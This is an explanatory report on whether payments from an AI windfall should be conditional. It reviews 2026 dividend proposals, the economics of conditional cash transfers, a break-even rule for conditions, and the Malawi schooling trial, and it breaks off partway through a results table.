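# Conditional or unconditional distribution of AI windfall gains

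## What an AI dividend is, and what it could be made conditional on

An AI dividend is a regular payment to members of the public from the profits, taxes or shares of companies that build or use advanced artificial intelligence. It would be funded by an AI windfall, meaning unusually large profits or public revenue from advanced AI. The idea borrows from places that already share income from a resource with their residents, as Alaska has done with oil since 1982. Its advocates expect AI to shift income from wages to whoever owns the machines. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argues that if intelligent machines produce more and people produce less, new wealth will go mostly to the owners unless more people become owners.

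Whoever designs such a payment has to decide who gets it and whether they must do anything for it. Every real programme has eligibility rules, which determine who can receive the money based on age, residence or citizenship. Behavioural conditions are optional and require recipients to do something, such as attend school, train or work. In 2026, the people who proposed AI dividends mostly left behavioural conditions out, while their critics mostly wanted them included.

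### Cash, services, shares or a fund

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the universal schemes a government could use to distribute an AI windfall into four types. Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash. Under universal basic services, it provides necessities such as food and housing for free. Under universal basic capital, each person receives assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, and collects the dividends. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the assets and distributes what they earn. These types overlap, since a sovereign wealth fund can pay residents cash, as Alaska's does, or support public services, as Norway's does.

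The form of a dividend limits what a condition can do. A monthly cash payment can stop the month after someone drops out of a training course. Shares are harder to use that way, because someone who already owns them keeps collecting dividends unless the law lets officials take the shares back. Services can in principle carry conditions too. For example, a public insurer can refuse to cover adults who have not worked enough hours.

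### The main proposals of 2026

The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. Each company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would issue the Treasury enough new shares to give it 50 percent of the company's equity. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's stake. This tax would cover data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics and AI models above a set size. A seven-member commission would manage the shares, and Congress could appropriate 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs.

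*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a June 18 press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, puts the first payments at more than $1,000 a person a year. That is consistent with distributing 5 percent of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, among the roughly 340 million people in the United States. The fund might not have the cash, though. The bill bars distributions that would require selling shares, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. To fund the payments, the companies would have to pay dividends of 5 percent of their market value every year, several times what large American companies typically pay.

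The bill neither attaches a behavioural condition to the payments nor rules one out. The money is for direct payments and for health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, "in such manner as Congress may provide", so a later law would settle the split between cash and services, the eligibility rules and any conditions. Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

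Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for the US House as a Democrat, designed a dividend that starts only if AI seriously damages employment. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* covered the launch in April and quoted him comparing the dividend to fire insurance. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores names three possible triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people in the labour force, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or a rapid AI-driven rise in productivity without matching job growth. Once an indicator crosses its threshold, the plan would fund direct payments, education and help for workers changing jobs, and public oversight of AI.

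Bores would raise the money from a tax on tokens (the units in which AI companies measure usage), from less generous tax treatment of AI investment that replaces workers, and from warrants, which give the government the right to buy shares in AI companies at a high price set in advance. The warrants would have value only if the companies succeed on an enormous scale, which is when Bores expects people to need the dividend. The article gives no threshold values and no amount per person. The campaign proposal places no conditions on recipients.

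OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder reported that the fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy. According to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal-scale policy overhaul to prepare America for superintelligence*, AI companies would supply part of the starting capital, and citizens would receive the returns directly, whatever their existing wealth. Neither report mentions a behavioural condition. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory".

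President Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", and in July The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks about a public holding in the company. In October, OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public-benefit fund, subject to shareholder approval, according to *美国左右两翼第一次握手，目标直指AI巨头的股权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The fund would belong to the company and is meant to support several causes, including help with labour-market disruption, so it is closer to corporate philanthropy than to a dividend.

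Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a June essay that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, governments will probably need to provide long-term income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force". Amodei thinks taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could finance a universal basic income. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) lists milder measures from the same essay for the period before that: tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. Amodei did not specify an amount or a behavioural condition for the income support. His phrase about a fraction of the labour force leaves open whether everyone would get the money or only people without work.

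Elon Musk's "universal high income" is the least detailed proposal. In April, Musk wrote that federal cheques would be the best answer to unemployment caused by AI, and that the income would be high because AI would produce so much. His statement gave no tax, amount or timetable. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes his forecast that work will become optional within 10 to 20 years, and anyone who believes that has little reason to make a payment conditional on work. The same article reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his mind, saying in May that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and that people should own a stake, perhaps as a share of computing power. *AI Is Reshaping Work* (Mureithi, 2026) still described both men's ideas as proposals at the end of November.

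Other politicians took up the phrase. James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Texas Senate seat, promised citizens "royalty checks" for the human ingenuity that AI companies had used (Knight, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an "AI Dividend" at the Center*, September 2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

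### Proposals that ask for something in return

Matt Weidinger of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, objected to the lack of conditions in the plans of Musk, Sanders and Trump. In the Washington Examiner's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn't Gotten the Memo* (2026), Weidinger described the plans as "work-free" cheques and doubted that either the mass unemployment or the promised abundance would arrive. Weidinger prefers the model of current welfare law. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 increased the number of able-bodied adults who must work, train or do community service at least part-time to keep food stamps or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

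Food stamps and Medicaid are an imperfect comparison because their recipients have already shown an agency that they are poor. An AI dividend of the kind Sanders or OpenAI describes would also go to people with good salaries or large savings. A work condition would make tens of millions of them report their hours to an agency for the first time to receive about $1,000 a year.

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, would spend the windfall on work. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he proposes a "compact of contribution" in which public money would create millions of jobs in care, teaching, counselling and rehabilitation, and guarantee a minimum standard of pay, leave and health care to anyone who works or contributes. He opposes a basic income partly because of its cost. Andrew Yang's 2020 campaign plan for $1,000 a month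 would cost over $3 trillion a year, and a universal payment that Altman once suggested would cost about $3.6 trillion. Sperling calculates that for roughly $1 trillion less, the country could fund or subsidise 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, give working families with young children $10,000, and still have money for wage bonuses, wage insurance and training.

Sperling also criticizes existing work requirements because people who qualify lose benefits over paperwork and because the rules ignore unpaid care. The compact would count serious caregiving and community service as contributions. But Sperling wants clear standards and strong fraud prevention wherever the state pays for them, and someone would have to apply those standards inside private homes. This may not require less paperwork than the existing rules.

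The technology investor Esther Dyson would ask for a fixed period of service. In *The case for Universal Basic…Service!*, she imagines everyone doing two years of full-time, paid work between the ages of 18 and 23, in programmes such as AmeriCorps, Head Start or the Peace Corps, and preferably far from home. Each yearly cohort has a little over 4 million Americans, so about 8 million would be serving at any time, compared with about half a million in civilian programmes and another 1.5 million in the military now. At $100,000 a year each for pay and training, this would cost about $800 billion a year, more than twice what the Sanders fund would distribute at first.

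Dyson would begin with volunteers and make service compulsory as soon as possible. A person who declined voluntary service would lose only the wage, but refusing compulsory service would break the law. Dyson does not settle what should happen to those who refuse.

Under a job guarantee, the state offers a job with no end date to anyone willing and able to work, usually at a living wage and with a preference for socially useful tasks. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, argues that a job guarantee and a basic income complement each other. Cash gives people security and room to choose, while a job can also give the long-term unemployed a daily structure, company and recognition, which cash does not reliably provide. Taking the job is voluntary, but people who decline it get no pay from the scheme.

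The British economist Anthony Atkinson defined contribution most broadly. His 1996 article "The Case for a Participation Income", in *The Political Quarterly*, proposed a basic income, without a means test, for everyone who takes part in society in some recognised way. It would go to employees, the self-employed, students, trainees, jobseekers, people who care for children or for elderly or disabled relatives, and volunteers in approved organisations, as well as people past pension age or too ill to work. Atkinson offered the design as a compromise because he thought voters who would reject an unconditional payment might accept one that required participation, broadly understood.

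If almost everybody qualifies for a participation income, the condition changes the behaviour of very few people, yet officials still have to establish who is caring for whom, and for how many hours, to find those few. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton made this objection in 2007. A government could answer it by checking very little, but the participation income would then be a basic income that requires a signed declaration.

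In *Resilient by Design* (2025), Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, combines a conditional programme with an unconditional one. AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. A Digital Dividend would give everyone a small cash payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If AI raises unemployment only temporarily, the insurance would provide most of the support. If jobs become permanently scarce, pushing people to look for work makes less sense, and the government can raise the dividend. The plan resembles a "floor and top-up", in which everyone receives an unconditional payment and those who meet a condition receive extra. However, officials would have to decide whose job loss AI caused, and 凤凰网 finds most advocates of wage insurance vague on this point.

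### What counts as a behavioural condition

Kasy and Lehner call a job guarantee "unconditional" because applicants need no work history and do not have to use up their savings first. But it is conditional under the definition given at the start, because the pay depends on doing the job. Disagreements like this one arise because people use the same word for different rules.

A behavioural condition requires the recipient to do something during the programme, such as attend school, work a certain number of hours or apply for jobs. An eligibility rule defines who can receive the dividend. Talarico and OpenAI refer to citizens, for instance, while the Sanders bill refers to every man, woman and child in the United States, which would include millions of immigrants if Congress kept to that wording. A residence requirement is close to a behavioural condition because people can move, but it counts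 here as an eligibility rule because its purpose is to define the community that pays and receives. Eligibility rules aren't necessarily more lenient than behavioural conditions. Kasy and Lehner note that a residence requirement might exclude more people than the work-history rules of ordinary welfare.

A means test reduces or removes the payment as income or wealth rises. It can change behaviour, because a person who earns more receives less, but it does not require anyone to do anything. A spending restriction applies after the money has arrived. Food stamps can buy only food, and a government that hands out shares may forbid people to sell them. Altman's idea of paying people in computing power is not a strict spending restriction in the version 凤凰网 quotes, because people could resell it.

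An economic trigger starts payments to everyone at once. Under Bores's plan, no individual can bring the payment forward or lose it through their own conduct, so the trigger gives nobody a reason to work, study or stop working. It does give power to whoever defines the indicator. Last, a labelled transfer is cash that the payer says is for a purpose, such as schooling, without enforcing that purpose. The label may still influence how families use the money.

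| Proposal | Who qualifies | What starts the payments | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | People in the United States; Congress to define | A yearly act of Congress | Nothing in the bill |
| Bores's AI dividend | Americans | Economic indicators past a threshold | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Every citizen | Returns on the fund | Nothing |
| Amodei's income support | Much of the labour force, or everyone | A lasting fall in demand for labour | Nothing |
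| Musk's universal high income | Everyone | Unemployment caused by AI | Nothing |
| Sperling's compact | Workers and others who contribute, partly by need | No trigger | Work, care or serious community service |
| Dyson's service | People aged 18 to 23 | No trigger | Two years of full-time service |
| Job guarantee | Anyone willing and able to work | No trigger | The job |
| Atkinson's participation income | Adults, with exemptions for age and illness | No trigger | Work, study, care, volunteer or look for work |
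| Marinescu's insurance | Workers displaced by AI | Loss of a job or of wages | Meet the terms of unemployment support or retraining |
| Marinescu's Digital Dividend | Everyone | Small at first; grows if jobs stay scarce | Nothing |

### How researchers test a condition

In a randomized trial, researchers use a lottery to decide who receives a programme. The groups should therefore be alike on average in everything else, including motivation and other things that nobody can measure, so a later difference between them is good evidence of what the programme did. Testing a behavioural condition requires three groups. Suppose that 70 percent of teenagers attend school in a group that gets no money, 76 percent in a group that gets cash unconditionally, and 80 percent in a group that gets the same cash only if they attend. The conditional programme raised attendance by 10 percentage points, of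 which 6 came from the money and 4 from the condition. Small samples make such differences uncertain, so researchers report a range around each one. Researchers also cannot learn from a two-year trial in a few hundred villages how a permanent national payment would affect wages, prices or elections.

Conditional cash transfers, which stop or shrink when the recipient misses a behavioural condition, spread because of a Mexican trial that had no group receiving cash without conditions. Mexico launched Progresa in August 1997 to replace food subsidies that Santiago Levy, then a deputy finance minister, considered wasteful. Progresa paid mothers in poor rural households if their children attended at least 85 percent of school days and the family kept its clinic appointments. The government could not reach every village at once, so it partly randomised the order. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation,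 320 started in 1998 and 186 waited until the end of 1999. Researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute found higher enrolment in the villages that started early, especially at the move from primary to secondary school. Brazilian cities had begun similar schemes in 1995, but Mexico had trial evidence, and other governments followed. The World Bank counted conditional transfers in 2 countries in 1997, 27 in 2008 and 64 in 2014. However, the waiting villages had received neither money nor conditions, so the trial measured the combined effect of the two and could not show how many of the children would have gone to school if their mothers had received the same cash without conditions.

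### Four tests for a condition

Anyone who wants to put a behavioural condition on an AI dividend first has to show that the condition changes behaviour more than the same money would without it, and that the change is worth the cost of checking and the harm to people who lose the payment. The best evidence comes from trials that compare conditional payments, unconditional payments and no payment. Success in one setting does not guarantee success in another. A condition that gets twelve-year-olds into a village school may not get laid-off accountants back into work, because their jobs may no longer exist.

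Even an effective condition can be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's own judgement of what is good for them. Kasy and Lehner's economic version of the objection is that if people choose what is best for themselves, a condition can only leave recipients worse off than the same money without one, because it removes options and adds none. A defender has to deny that people choose what is best for themselves or show that someone else benefits. Trammell and Ho list both replies in the related debate over cash and in-kind benefits: people may make predictable mistakes, such as saving too little, and their choices may affect others. Parents' decisions about their child's schooling are a plausible example of the second. The argument is harder to make for a competent adult, though some defenders don't appeal to the recipient's good at all and instead argue that people who share in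 a common product owe something back.

A condition also creates jobs and contracts for the people who write it, check compliance and penalize those who don't comply. Administrative capture is the use of power over the dividend to benefit officials, politicians or contractors. A fund that pays everyone equally without conditions can also be captured, since somebody votes its shares and sets the amount, so the evidence has to show how much a condition adds to the risk.

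The remaining test is political legitimacy, meaning that the public accepts the rule as fair and keeps the programme when governments change. Sperling and Weidinger want very different welfare states, but both cite polls to argue that Americans prefer aid in return for effort. Alaska's dividend poses a problem for this argument, because it has never required anyone to work and has continued under every governor since 1982.

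## How a condition changes behaviour, and what it costs those who do not meet it

### The income effect and the price effect

A conditional transfer makes a household richer, as any cash does, and also makes the required behaviour cheaper compared with the alternatives. Economists call the resulting changes in behaviour the income effect and the price effect (or substitution effect). An unconditional transfer has only an income effect.

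A family whose teenage daughter could earn $60 a month gives up that wage if she goes to school. If the government gives the family $25 a month unconditionally, they can better afford to do without her wage, but school still costs them $60. If the government pays the $25 only while she attends, they give up $60 and gain $25, so school costs them $35. Parents who value a month of school at $45 would therefore send her only if the payment required it. Those who value it at $70 would send her either way. Those who value it at $20 would keep her at work either way, and would get nothing under the conditional programme.

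Economic theory can predict the direction of the cash's effect and the condition's effect but not their relative size, as Berk Özler and Francisco Ferreira point out in the World Bank's *Conditions work! But are they a good thing? (Part I)*. Bergstrom and Dodds (2021), in *The targeting benefit of conditional cash transfers*, separated the two effects in Mexico's Progresa by using grants for younger siblings. Almost all children under 12 already went to school, so a grant for a younger child worked like unconditional cash for parents deciding whether to send an older one. In an account of an early version of the work, Bergstrom reported that this cash raised older children's enrolment by about a third as much as the same amount of conditional money, so the condition accounted for about two-thirds of the conditional money's effect.

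The price effect also depends on whether people believe there is a condition. According to the World Bank post, enrolment in Ecuador rose much more among families who thought the payments had a schooling condition than among those who thought they had none. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so the families may have differed in other ways.

Extra income and a schooling condition usually both encourage schooling. For paid work, income and a condition have opposite effects, because extra income lets people work less while a work condition raises the reward for having a job. The income effect on work may be small in poor countries, where *Social Protection in the Developing World* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that cash transfers had no measurable effect on how much adults work.

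A condition's effect on behaviour depends on how much money is offered relative to the effort required. A rule requiring 20 hours of work a week amounts to about 1,000 hours a year. It would add about $1 to the reward for each hour if applied to the $1,000 a year that Sanders expects his fund to pay at first, and about $12 if applied to the $12,000 a year in Andrew Yang's 2020 plan. A work condition on a small dividend would therefore change few decisions about whether to take a job.

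### Who changes and who goes unpaid

People who would have met a condition anyway receive the money without changing anything except doing the paperwork. A condition has an effect only through the people who change what they do, and some of them may be worse off than if they had received the same cash unconditionally. Bryan, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Encouragement and distortionary effects of conditional cash transfers*, warn that a condition can distort behaviour in ways that lower recipients' welfare. For example, a laid-off worker might take a useless course to keep a dividend when looking after a grandchild would have done more good.

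People who do not meet the condition lose the money. Anagol, Fujiwara and Navarrete (2025), in *Conditioning Out the Poor?*, counted them in five randomized evaluations of conditional transfers. The most basic condition was school enrolment, and the share of eligible children who were not enrolled was 9 percent in Nicaragua, 16 percent in Tanzania, 20 percent in Mexico, 21 percent in Morocco and 37 percent in Malawi. Before the programme in Malawi, these children's households consumed 25 percent less per person than the households of children who met the condition. The gap was 4 to 6 percent in Mexico, Morocco and Tanzania, and in Nicaragua the small group who missed the condition was slightly better off.

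Anagol and colleagues then compared each programme with an imaginary one that spends the same budget on smaller, unconditional payments to every eligible child. They assumed that an extra dollar matters more to a poorer household, and at this stage they ignored any benefit from additional schooling. On those assumptions, Malawi's conditional programme delivered 67.5 percent of the welfare gain of its unconditional alternative, and the other four programmes delivered 93 to 100 percent. More than half of Malawi's shortfall would remain even if the unpaid households had been no poorer than the paid ones, because a large payment to some households does less good than the same money split among all of them.

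A government can try to avoid paying people who would comply anyway. *Making Conditional Cash Transfer Programs More Efficient*, by Alain de Janvry and Elisabeth Sadoulet, used Progresa data to show that the programme could gain a lot by concentrating on children whose enrolment the money was likely to change, who are mostly teenagers. But teenagers are also the most likely to stay out of school despite the offer, so more of them go unpaid. When Anagol and colleagues looked only at Mexican children aged 13 and over, the welfare gain from the conditional programme fell to about 84 percent of the gain from an unconditional one.

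### Why economists defend conditions

Das, Do and Özler (2005), in *Reassessing Conditional Cash Transfer Programs*, found that governments use conditions both to change behaviour that does not match what society wants and to identify poor households.

A government can justify changing a household's behaviour only if it values the behaviour more than the household does. In Banerjee and colleagues' formula, *D* is the full value of a child's schooling and *a* is the fraction of it that the parents take into account. The parents ignore the remaining (1 − *a*)*D*, and only this part can justify a condition. Suppose a year of school is worth $5,000, the parents count $3,000 of that, and the child could earn $3,500 by working instead. The parents choose the job. If a condition leads them to choose school, society gains $5,000 of schooling and loses $3,500 of earnings, a net gain of $1,500. The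 net gain is always smaller than the ignored part (here $2,000), because parents choose the job only when it pays more than the value they put on school.

Parents may ignore part of the value of schooling for several reasons. They may care less about a child's future than the child will, not know how much schooling raises earnings, or give too little weight to anything years away. Some of the benefit may also go to neighbours, employers and taxpayers. In the World Bank's *Conditions work! But are they a good thing? (Part II)*, Özler and Ferreira accept that such problems are possible but doubt that a condition is the best remedy for each one. If parents underestimate the returns to schooling, for instance, a government could run an information campaign and pay them unconditionally, so that nobody would lose the money.

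An adult who skips a training course bears most of the consequences personally, so the case for a condition on an adult's dividend has to rest on poor information, short-sightedness or benefits to others. If the government's reason is that workers are poorly informed, it has to know better than they do which skills employers will want, which is difficult while AI is changing the demand for skills.

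Bergstrom and Dodds argue that conditions can help identify needy families. A family that sends a teenager to school gives up the wage the teenager could have earned. In rural Mexico, children aged 12 to 15 who worked earned about 80 percent as much as their fathers, according to Bergstrom. Of two families with similar parental earnings, the one with a child in school could therefore have much less to spend. A schooling condition directs money to that family, but it also excludes families too poor to give up the wage. Bergstrom and Dodds found that the benefit of this targeting and the harm from the exclusion were of similar size in Progresa, and calculated that a third of the budget should be conditional on these grounds alone.

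A training or unpaid-care condition on an AI dividend could direct money to people with reduced earnings, since people often give up earnings to train or provide care. A paid-work condition would do the opposite, directing money to people who already have a wage and away from people who have lost theirs.

Mookherjee and Napel (2021), in *Welfare Rationales for Conditionality of Cash Transfers*, treat a condition as a form of insurance. In their model, parents do not know in advance how much it will cost to educate their child, because children differ in ability and other respects, and no insurer covers the risk. Suppose two parents each earn $30,000. One can educate her child for $6,000 and does so, leaving $24,000 to spend. The other would have to pay $15,000, decides against it and keeps $30,000. If the government taxes each parent $1,000 and gives the $2,000 to the one who invests, they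 have $25,000 and $29,000. Before learning which child they will have, both parents would prefer this arrangement, and it also encourages education.

Because each income group finances its own payments, the scheme does not take from the poor to help the rich. Mookherjee and Napel prove that a well-designed version is better than both no transfers and an unconditional basic income, even if parents already value education fully. Without the uncertainty, the advantage disappears, and in a one-period version of the model the condition only makes recipients worse off. The proof leaves out the cost of checking and enforcing the condition.

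Retraining after a layoff is uncertain in a similar way, so a dividend that paid everyone slightly less and trainees slightly more could provide the same kind of insurance. But in the model, a parent who declines to invest has more to spend than one who invests, whereas a 58-year-old accountant who declines to retrain because it would take too long may need the money more than someone who retrains.

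### If production no longer needs human work

If AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people can, work conditions also raise the question of who should work at all. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, imagine a planner who wants the greatest total welfare and can assign work and income directly. The planner gives everyone the same income and assigns work only to people who produce enough to justify the free time they lose. As machines produce more, the planner releases the least productive workers first and eventually everyone, except people who enjoy their jobs enough to keep working when they are no longer needed. Welfare systems that push people with low earning power into jobs do roughly the reverse, since these are the people the planner would release first.

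In this model, the government should reward work only for benefits that workers do not take into account themselves. In simplified notation, the best subsidy for a unit of work is

*s* = (*E* + *I*) / *M*

where *E* is the benefit to other people that the market does not pay for, *I* is the benefit to the worker that the worker overlooks, and *M* is the value of an extra dollar to that worker. Friendships among colleagues and political stability would count towards *E*. An isolated person who turns down a job that would have made him happier is an example of *I*. Either term can be negative, since commuters slow each other down and people who work hard for status lower the status of others.

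The wage does not appear in the formula, because workers already take it into account. So the formula could still support a work subsidy after wages have fallen to zero, if work still had enough of these other benefits. Workers pay taxes, and Banerjee and colleagues note that a change in how much people work affects everyone else through the public budget. In practice, this large benefit would be gone, because a job that produces almost nothing yields almost no tax.

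The evidence on the remaining benefits is mixed. Korinek and Juelfs cite research which found that losing a job harms mental and physical health, family life and even the education of the worker's children, but also research which found that retirement makes people happier on average. Both groups are out of work, so much of the harm of unemployment may come from lost income, stigma or having nothing to replace the job. Korinek and Juelfs expect that society would eventually find better ways to provide company and purpose, though they present this as a conjecture. They would support jobs for people who want them during the transition, and prefer a basic income without a work requirement once labour is redundant.

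Labour may not become redundant, though. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, distinguish full automation from a future in which some essential tasks still need people. Under full automation, the share of income paid as wages falls towards zero. In the other case, workers move into the remaining tasks and earn high pay. That pay would already be a strong incentive to work, so a condition on the dividend would add little.

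### A break-even rule

A single formula can weigh the behaviour that a condition changes against the costs of checking people and leaving some of them unpaid. Let:

- *u* be the share of people who comply when the payment is unconditional
- *c* be the share who comply when it is conditional
- *e* be the share of compliers whom officials wrongly refuse
- *m* be the cost of checking, per person covered
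- *L* be the net loss to society when one person goes unpaid
- *V* be the value to society of one more complier, after subtracting what that person gives up to comply

The condition changes the behaviour of a share *c* − *u*. The unpaid are the people who do not comply, 1 − *c*, and the compliers whom officials refuse by mistake, *ec*. The condition pays if

*V*(*c* − *u*) > *m* + *L*[(1 − *c*) + *ec*]

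In an illustrative example, not drawn from any real programme, 840 of 1,000 people would comply without the condition and 900 comply with it. Officials wrongly refuse 5 percent of those 900, or 45 people, and another 100 do not comply, so 145 go unpaid. Checking costs $30 a person, or $30,000. If the cost per unpaid person, *L*, is $500, that adds $72,500, for a total of $102,500. The condition changed the behaviour of only 60 people, so each change must be worth more than about $1,710 to justify the condition. If *L* is $5,000, each must be worth more than about $12,580.

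| Assumption | Value needed per additional complier |
|---|---|
| Base case, *L* = $500 | $1,710 |
| No wrongful refusals | $1,330 |
| Free checking | $1,210 |
| 870 of 1,000 would comply without the condition | $3,420 |
| *L* = $5,000 | $12,580 |

The threshold doubles if 870 people would have complied anyway, because the condition then changes half as many people's behaviour at the same cost. A good estimate of *c* − *u* is therefore very important, and getting one requires a trial with an unconditional group.

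Anagol and colleagues solve a related problem with real data, leaving out checking costs and mistakes. They ask how much more than a baseline estimate the government must value the extra schooling before the conditional programme matches the unconditional one. For Malawi the answer is about twice the baseline if a child's schooling raises household consumption by 3 percent for 50 years. If the baseline is instead the most that parents' own choices imply the schooling is worth, the answer is about nine times. Whether the condition pays therefore depends heavily on how far one trusts the parents' judgement. (The Malawi trial itself found that the condition kept more girls in school than cash alone did.)

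### Why a larger payment is not simply a stronger incentive

*L* is often smaller than the payment, because money withheld from one person can go to someone else. *L* counts only the extra good the money would have done the person who lost it. Suppose someone living on $10,000 a year loses a dividend, and the money goes to people with the same income who did receive theirs. Suppose also that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 10 percent raise is worth the same to everyone. *L* is then about $50 for a $1,000 dividend and about $5,300 for a $12,000 dividend. A payment 12 times as large produces a loss about 110 times as large, because with the larger dividend the refused person lives on less than half of what the others have. If extra money loses its value faster as people get richer, as Anagol and colleagues assume, the two losses are about $155 and $30,000.

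A larger payment also raises *c*, since people have more to gain by complying. Suppose a larger dividend raises *L* from $500 to $5,000 and compliance from 90 to 95 percent, with everything else as in the base case. Each additional complier must then be worth about $4,700, up from $1,710. Even if everyone complied, the threshold would be $1,750, because officials would still wrongly refuse 50 people in 1,000.

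With a small dividend, the harm to people who do not receive it is minor and the cost of checking matters more. If checking costs $30 a person and the condition produces 60 changes per 1,000 people, each change must be worth $500 just to cover the cost of checking. A $1,000 dividend that requires half-time work would probably produce fewer than 60 changes, because it adds only $1 an hour to the reward for working. A government could limit the harm from a large dividend by making only part of it conditional, but this would also weaken the incentive.

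## The Malawi trial of cash with and without a schooling condition

The first trial to compare conditional cash, unconditional cash and no cash ran in 2008 and 2009 in Zomba, a poor farming district in southern Malawi. Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011) reported in *Cash or Condition?* that conditional cash kept more girls in school, while unconditional cash did more to delay marriage and pregnancy.

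### How the trial worked

The researchers chose 176 areas of about 250 households each and listed every girl and young woman there aged 13 to 22 who had never married. They left out those who were married because married girls and women in the district rarely attend school. About 87 percent of those listed were in school, and only they took part in the comparison between conditional and unconditional cash.

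A lottery assigned whole areas rather than individual girls. Nobody received payments in 88 areas, schoolgirls received conditional offers in 46, and schoolgirls received unconditional offers in 27. In the other 15, only girls who had already left school received offers, so that the researchers could look for effects on their neighbours. The comparison covers 1,495 girls without payments, 506 with conditional offers and 283 with unconditional offers. Estimates for the unconditional group are less certain because it is small.

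Parents received $4, $6, $8 or $10 a month, depending on a draw for their area, and each girl received $1 to $5 of her own, set by a public lottery. Together the payments averaged $10 a month for ten months a year, nearly 10 percent of the average Malawian household's consumption. The programme also paid secondary-school fees for girls in the conditional group. To keep the offers equal, it paid the average fee in cash, which it called a bonus, to unconditional households with a daughter eligible for secondary school.

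A girl in the conditional group had to attend at least 80 percent of school days. Staff checked her attendance every month and withheld the next payment if she fell short. They never dropped anyone from the program, so payments resumed once attendance recovered. Teachers might have falsified registers out of kindness or for bribes, so staff visited a random selection of schools and called the roll. The register matched their count in every school but one, and they then stopped these visits because of the expense. A girl in the unconditional group only had to turn up at the pay point.

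After the trial, interviewers spoke to 15 girls from the unconditional group, and only one had feared losing her money if she missed school. But the girls knew about the condition others faced, and they saw the whole programme as support for education. Their payment was therefore a little like a labelled transfer, and cash with no link to schooling might have kept fewer of them in school.

### Schooling and test scores

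Unconditional cash raised enrolment more than conditional cash in the girls' own reports, but less in their teachers' reports. The girls' reports show that unconditional cash added 0.41 terms of enrolment over the six terms of the trial and conditional cash added 0.23. The teachers' reports show gains of 0.23 terms with unconditional cash and 0.54 with conditional cash, so the unconditional effect was 43 percent as large as the conditional one.

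Baird and colleagues trust the teachers' reports over the girls' own because they could compare both with school attendance registers. Among girls without payments who said they were in school in the middle term of 2009, 17 percent had not attended once that term. False reports were equally common in the unconditional group but less than half as common in the conditional group, where girls knew staff were checking. Teachers wrongly reported girls as enrolled about 5 percent of the time, with no clear difference between the groups.

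According to their teachers, girls without payments were enrolled for about 80% of terms, compared with 84% for girls given unconditional cash and 89% for girls given conditional cash. The condition added 0.3 terms per girl over two years, or roughly one month of school. Among enrolled girls, those in the conditional group also attended school for over ten more days in 2009 than those without payments. The estimated gain for the unconditional group was somewhat smaller, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero or from the conditional group's gain.

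The researchers then tested the girls at home. English reading scores rose by 0.14 standard deviations in the conditional group, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th to about the 56th percentile, but did not rise in the unconditional group. The conditional group also did better in mathematics and on a test of reasoning with patterns. The unconditional group's average rose nearly as much on the reasoning test, but chance could explain that result. The two paid groups clearly differed only in English, and even there the evidence is modest (*p* = 0.07).

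In the conditional group, households offered the minimum of $5 a month gained as much schooling as those offered more. Without the condition, $5 had little effect, and Baird and colleagues estimate that parents would have needed more than $10 a month to produce the same enrolment. This is the trial's best evidence for conditions, but most of these girls would have stayed in school anyway, so the condition required little of them, much less than a rule requiring 20 hours of work a week would.

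### Why unconditional cash delayed marriage and pregnancy

The researchers interviewed the girls again in the first half of 2010, just after the payments ended. The table shows the changes relative to girls who received no payments, with 95 percent ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Without payments | Change with unconditional cash | Change with conditional cash |
|---|---|---|---|
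| Terms enrolled, out of 6 | 4.8 | +0.23 (−0.04 to 0.50) | +0.54 (0.28 to 0.79) |
| English score, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.03 (−0.19 to 0.13) | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) |
| Ever married | 18.0% | −7.9 points (−12.2 to −3.6) | −1.2 points (−5.9 to 3.5) |
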